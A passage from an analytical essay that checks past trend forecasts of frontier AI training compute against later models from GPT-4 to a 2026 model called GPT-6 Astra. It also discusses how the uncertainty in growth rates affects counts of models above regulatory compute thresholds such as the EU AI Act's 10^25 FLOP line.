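That miss is not strong evidence against the growth rate, because thirteen months is too short for the slope to matter much. The 95% interval for the doubling time was about 8 to 18 months. Doubling every 8 months gives a forecast of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and doubling every 18 months gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, both far below GPT-4. Reaching GPT-4 from the end of the trend line would have required growth of about 20x per year. No estimate of the recent trend is that high, so GPT-4 must have been well above the trend.

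A rough prediction interval also suggests that GPT-4's training compute was not very surprising for a record. With 20 models spread evenly over the period and a scatter of 0.5 OOM, the 90% interval for a new large-scale model in March 2023 extends a factor of 10 above and below the trend, and GPT-4 is almost exactly at the upper end.

The trend does worse over a longer period. By July 2025, it would have reached 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. The shortfall has grown from tenfold to about 35-fold, while the rough prediction interval has widened only from a factor of 10 to 14. If the line had the right slope but was too low, the shortfall would have stayed about the same. Compute grew 24-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, whereas a doubling time of 9.9 months would have given a factor of 7.

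The large-scale trend thus underestimated the training compute of later models. An analyst who replaced OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time with the 2022 figure would have gone from a large overestimate to a smaller but growing underestimate.

### Growth of 4x to 5x from GPT-3

Epoch AI tested its 2024 growth estimates by projecting forward from GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade. Growth of 4x per year gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's date and 4 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Growth of 5x per year gave 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates of the models' training compute, 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, lie between the two forecasts.

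This was only partly a test on new data. Both models were in the database from which Epoch AI had estimated growth of 4x to 5x, so they had already influenced the rates being tested. Epoch AI also knew how much compute both models had used when it chose GPT-3 as the starting model. Because both forecasts start from GPT-3, anything unusual about that model affects them equally, so the two results are not independent.

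Gemini Ultra is also a poor model for choosing between 4x and 5x, because its compute estimate is partly based on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI used scores to estimate compute for models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The 4x and 5x forecasts for December 2023 differ by the same factor, so an average error could move Gemini Ultra from one forecast to the other.

A fairer test uses only information available in mid-2020. Epoch AI's fits to data up to June 2020 give growth of 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. The frontier estimate is clearly higher than the 5x per year that Epoch AI called similar to the frontier trend before 2020. The forecasts below start from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and are not Epoch AI's.

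| Growth rate from data to June 2020 | Forecast for GPT-4's date | Forecast for Gemini Ultra's date |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 3.2x | 8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Frontier models, 6.9x | 7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI considered this wider range reasonably consistent with what happened. Both models fall inside it, but the upper forecast for Gemini Ultra is 15 times the lower one. The 90% intervals around the two growth rates were 2.7x to 3.8x per year for notable models and 5.9x to 8.0x for frontier models. Actual growth from GPT-3 was 4.5x per year to GPT-4 and 4.2x per year to Gemini Ultra, and neither rate falls within either interval.

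Using the frontier sample would not have improved the forecasts, even though it seemed the most relevant to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which were frontier models. The frontier rate overestimated Gemini Ultra's compute almost sixfold, while the rate for notable models underestimated it by a factor of less than three. The frontier fit included years of faster growth before the slowdown around 2018, and in mid-2020 there were too few later models to show clearly that growth had changed.

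### The same forecast after 2024

Extending the forecast that starts from GPT-3 to models released since Epoch AI's analysis tests the 4x to 5x range. The calculations below use unrounded dates, so the first two rows differ slightly from Epoch AI's versions.

| Model | Date | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Forecast at 4x | Forecast at 5x | Growth per year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.5x |
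| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 4.2x |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 4.7x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 4.2x |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | just under 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 3.6x |

Epoch AI's range held for more than a year after publication. The training compute of both Grok models falls between the two forecasts, and neither model could have influenced the estimates. They are not independent tests, though, because the same company released them less than five months apart and their compute figures differ by less than 10%.

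Sources differ on which known training run was the largest as of late 2026. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest. If no larger run had taken place by then, growth since GPT-3 would have fallen to 3.2x per year. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives a higher figure of almost 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its figure for GPT-4 matches Epoch AI's, so its estimate for Astra may also come from Epoch AI.

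Astra used just under 10^27 FLOP, about half the amount forecast at 4x growth per year and an eighth of the amount forecast at 5x. The record for training compute at most doubled in the 14 months after Grok 4, so it grew no faster than about 1.8x per year.

If Astra's compute were underestimated by a factor of three, correcting the estimate would raise growth since GPT-3 to 4.3x. An error in that one estimate could therefore explain the shortfall from 4x growth, but it would less easily explain the shortfall from 5x.

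GPT-3 was probably above the trend, so it may also be a misleading starting point. If it was above the trend by a factor of three, growth of 5x per year would have brought the trend to about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, which is 2.7 times Astra's compute. Based on the fit to the 42 models since 2020, a rough 90% prediction interval for a single top-5 language model at that date runs from a quarter of the trend value to four times it. Astra would fall inside that interval, but a record model should normally be above the trend.

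Growth resumed after the stall of 2018 to 2020, so a slow year after Grok 4 does not prove that the trend has changed. A larger training run may also have gone unreported.

The little evidence about the next training runs does not suggest that compute will immediately return to the forecast. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of the earlier guess of 6 × 10^27. Growth of 4x per year from GPT-3 would pass the new figure in July 2026. A model that used the old figure and came out in mid-2027 would be close to that trend, so whether the forecast holds depends partly on which guess is right.

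For now, the data support growth of about 4.2x per year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The shortfall since then points to the lower end of the 4x to 5x range, but the shortfall is based on one uncertain estimate for one model.

### What the remaining spread costs a forecaster

Epoch AI's 2024 fits for recent growth in frontier training compute range from 3.3x to 5.3x per year. Two forecasts that start from the same model and use the lowest and highest of these rates will differ by a factor of (5.3 / 3.3)^4, or about 6.7, after four years.

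The disagreement looks smaller when measured in time. Compute grows tenfold in 23 months at 3.3x per year and in 17 months at 5.3x, so the two forecasters' dates for the first run ten times larger than today's would differ by only about six months. Their dates for a hundredfold increase would differ by about a year. Someone predicting when compute will reach a given level can therefore tolerate more uncertainty about the growth rate than someone predicting the amount of compute in a given year.

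Over short periods, the scatter of individual models affects a forecast more than the choice of growth rate does. Treating 3.3x to 5.3x per year as a 90% interval gives the slope a standard error of about 0.063 OOM per year. The resulting forecast error takes about five years to match the 0.33 OOM scatter of the top language models. A better estimate of the growth rate would therefore hardly improve a forecast of next year's largest run.

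Laws set compute thresholds, so some forecasts need to count the models above them instead of estimating the size of the largest model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. It averages growth rates of 6.3x and 3.4x per year, giving the slower rate three times the weight, and then adds random noise to the resulting 4.1x.

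Averaging two growth rates gives a different forecast from drawing one or the other in each simulation. Over four years, compute grows about 130-fold at 3.4x per year, 1,600-fold at 6.3x, and 280-fold at their weighted average of 4.1x. Averaging first puts most simulations near 4.1x, a rate neither source proposed, with a spread that depends on the amount of noise. Drawing the slower rate in three out of four simulations and the faster rate in the rest would keep both possibilities in the forecast, and compute would grow about 490-fold on average.

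The choice matters less than these figures suggest for a count of models above a low threshold. Suppose developers release 50 large models a year from 2025 to 2028, with the typical model's training compute starting at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and a scatter of 1 OOM around the typical value.

| Threshold | Models above it by end of 2028, growth of 3.3x | Growth of 5.3x |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 119 | 134 |
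| 10^27 FLOP | 14 | 28 |

The faster growth rate adds only 13% to the count at the lower threshold, because most models soon exceed that threshold at either rate. It doubles the count at the higher threshold, which is near the frontier for most of the period. The size of the largest run could therefore be much more uncertain than the count, which ranges from 103 to 306. A correct forecast of the 2028 count would be only weak evidence about which growth rate was right.

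Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) shows more of the uncertainty by using separate scenarios. In its median scenario, training compute grows 4.6x per year and about 30 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The count is about 10 in the conservative scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one. In the near term, these counts depend most on how many developers train models close to the size of the largest run, which the frontier growth rate does not measure. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train makes the upper end of the range less likely.
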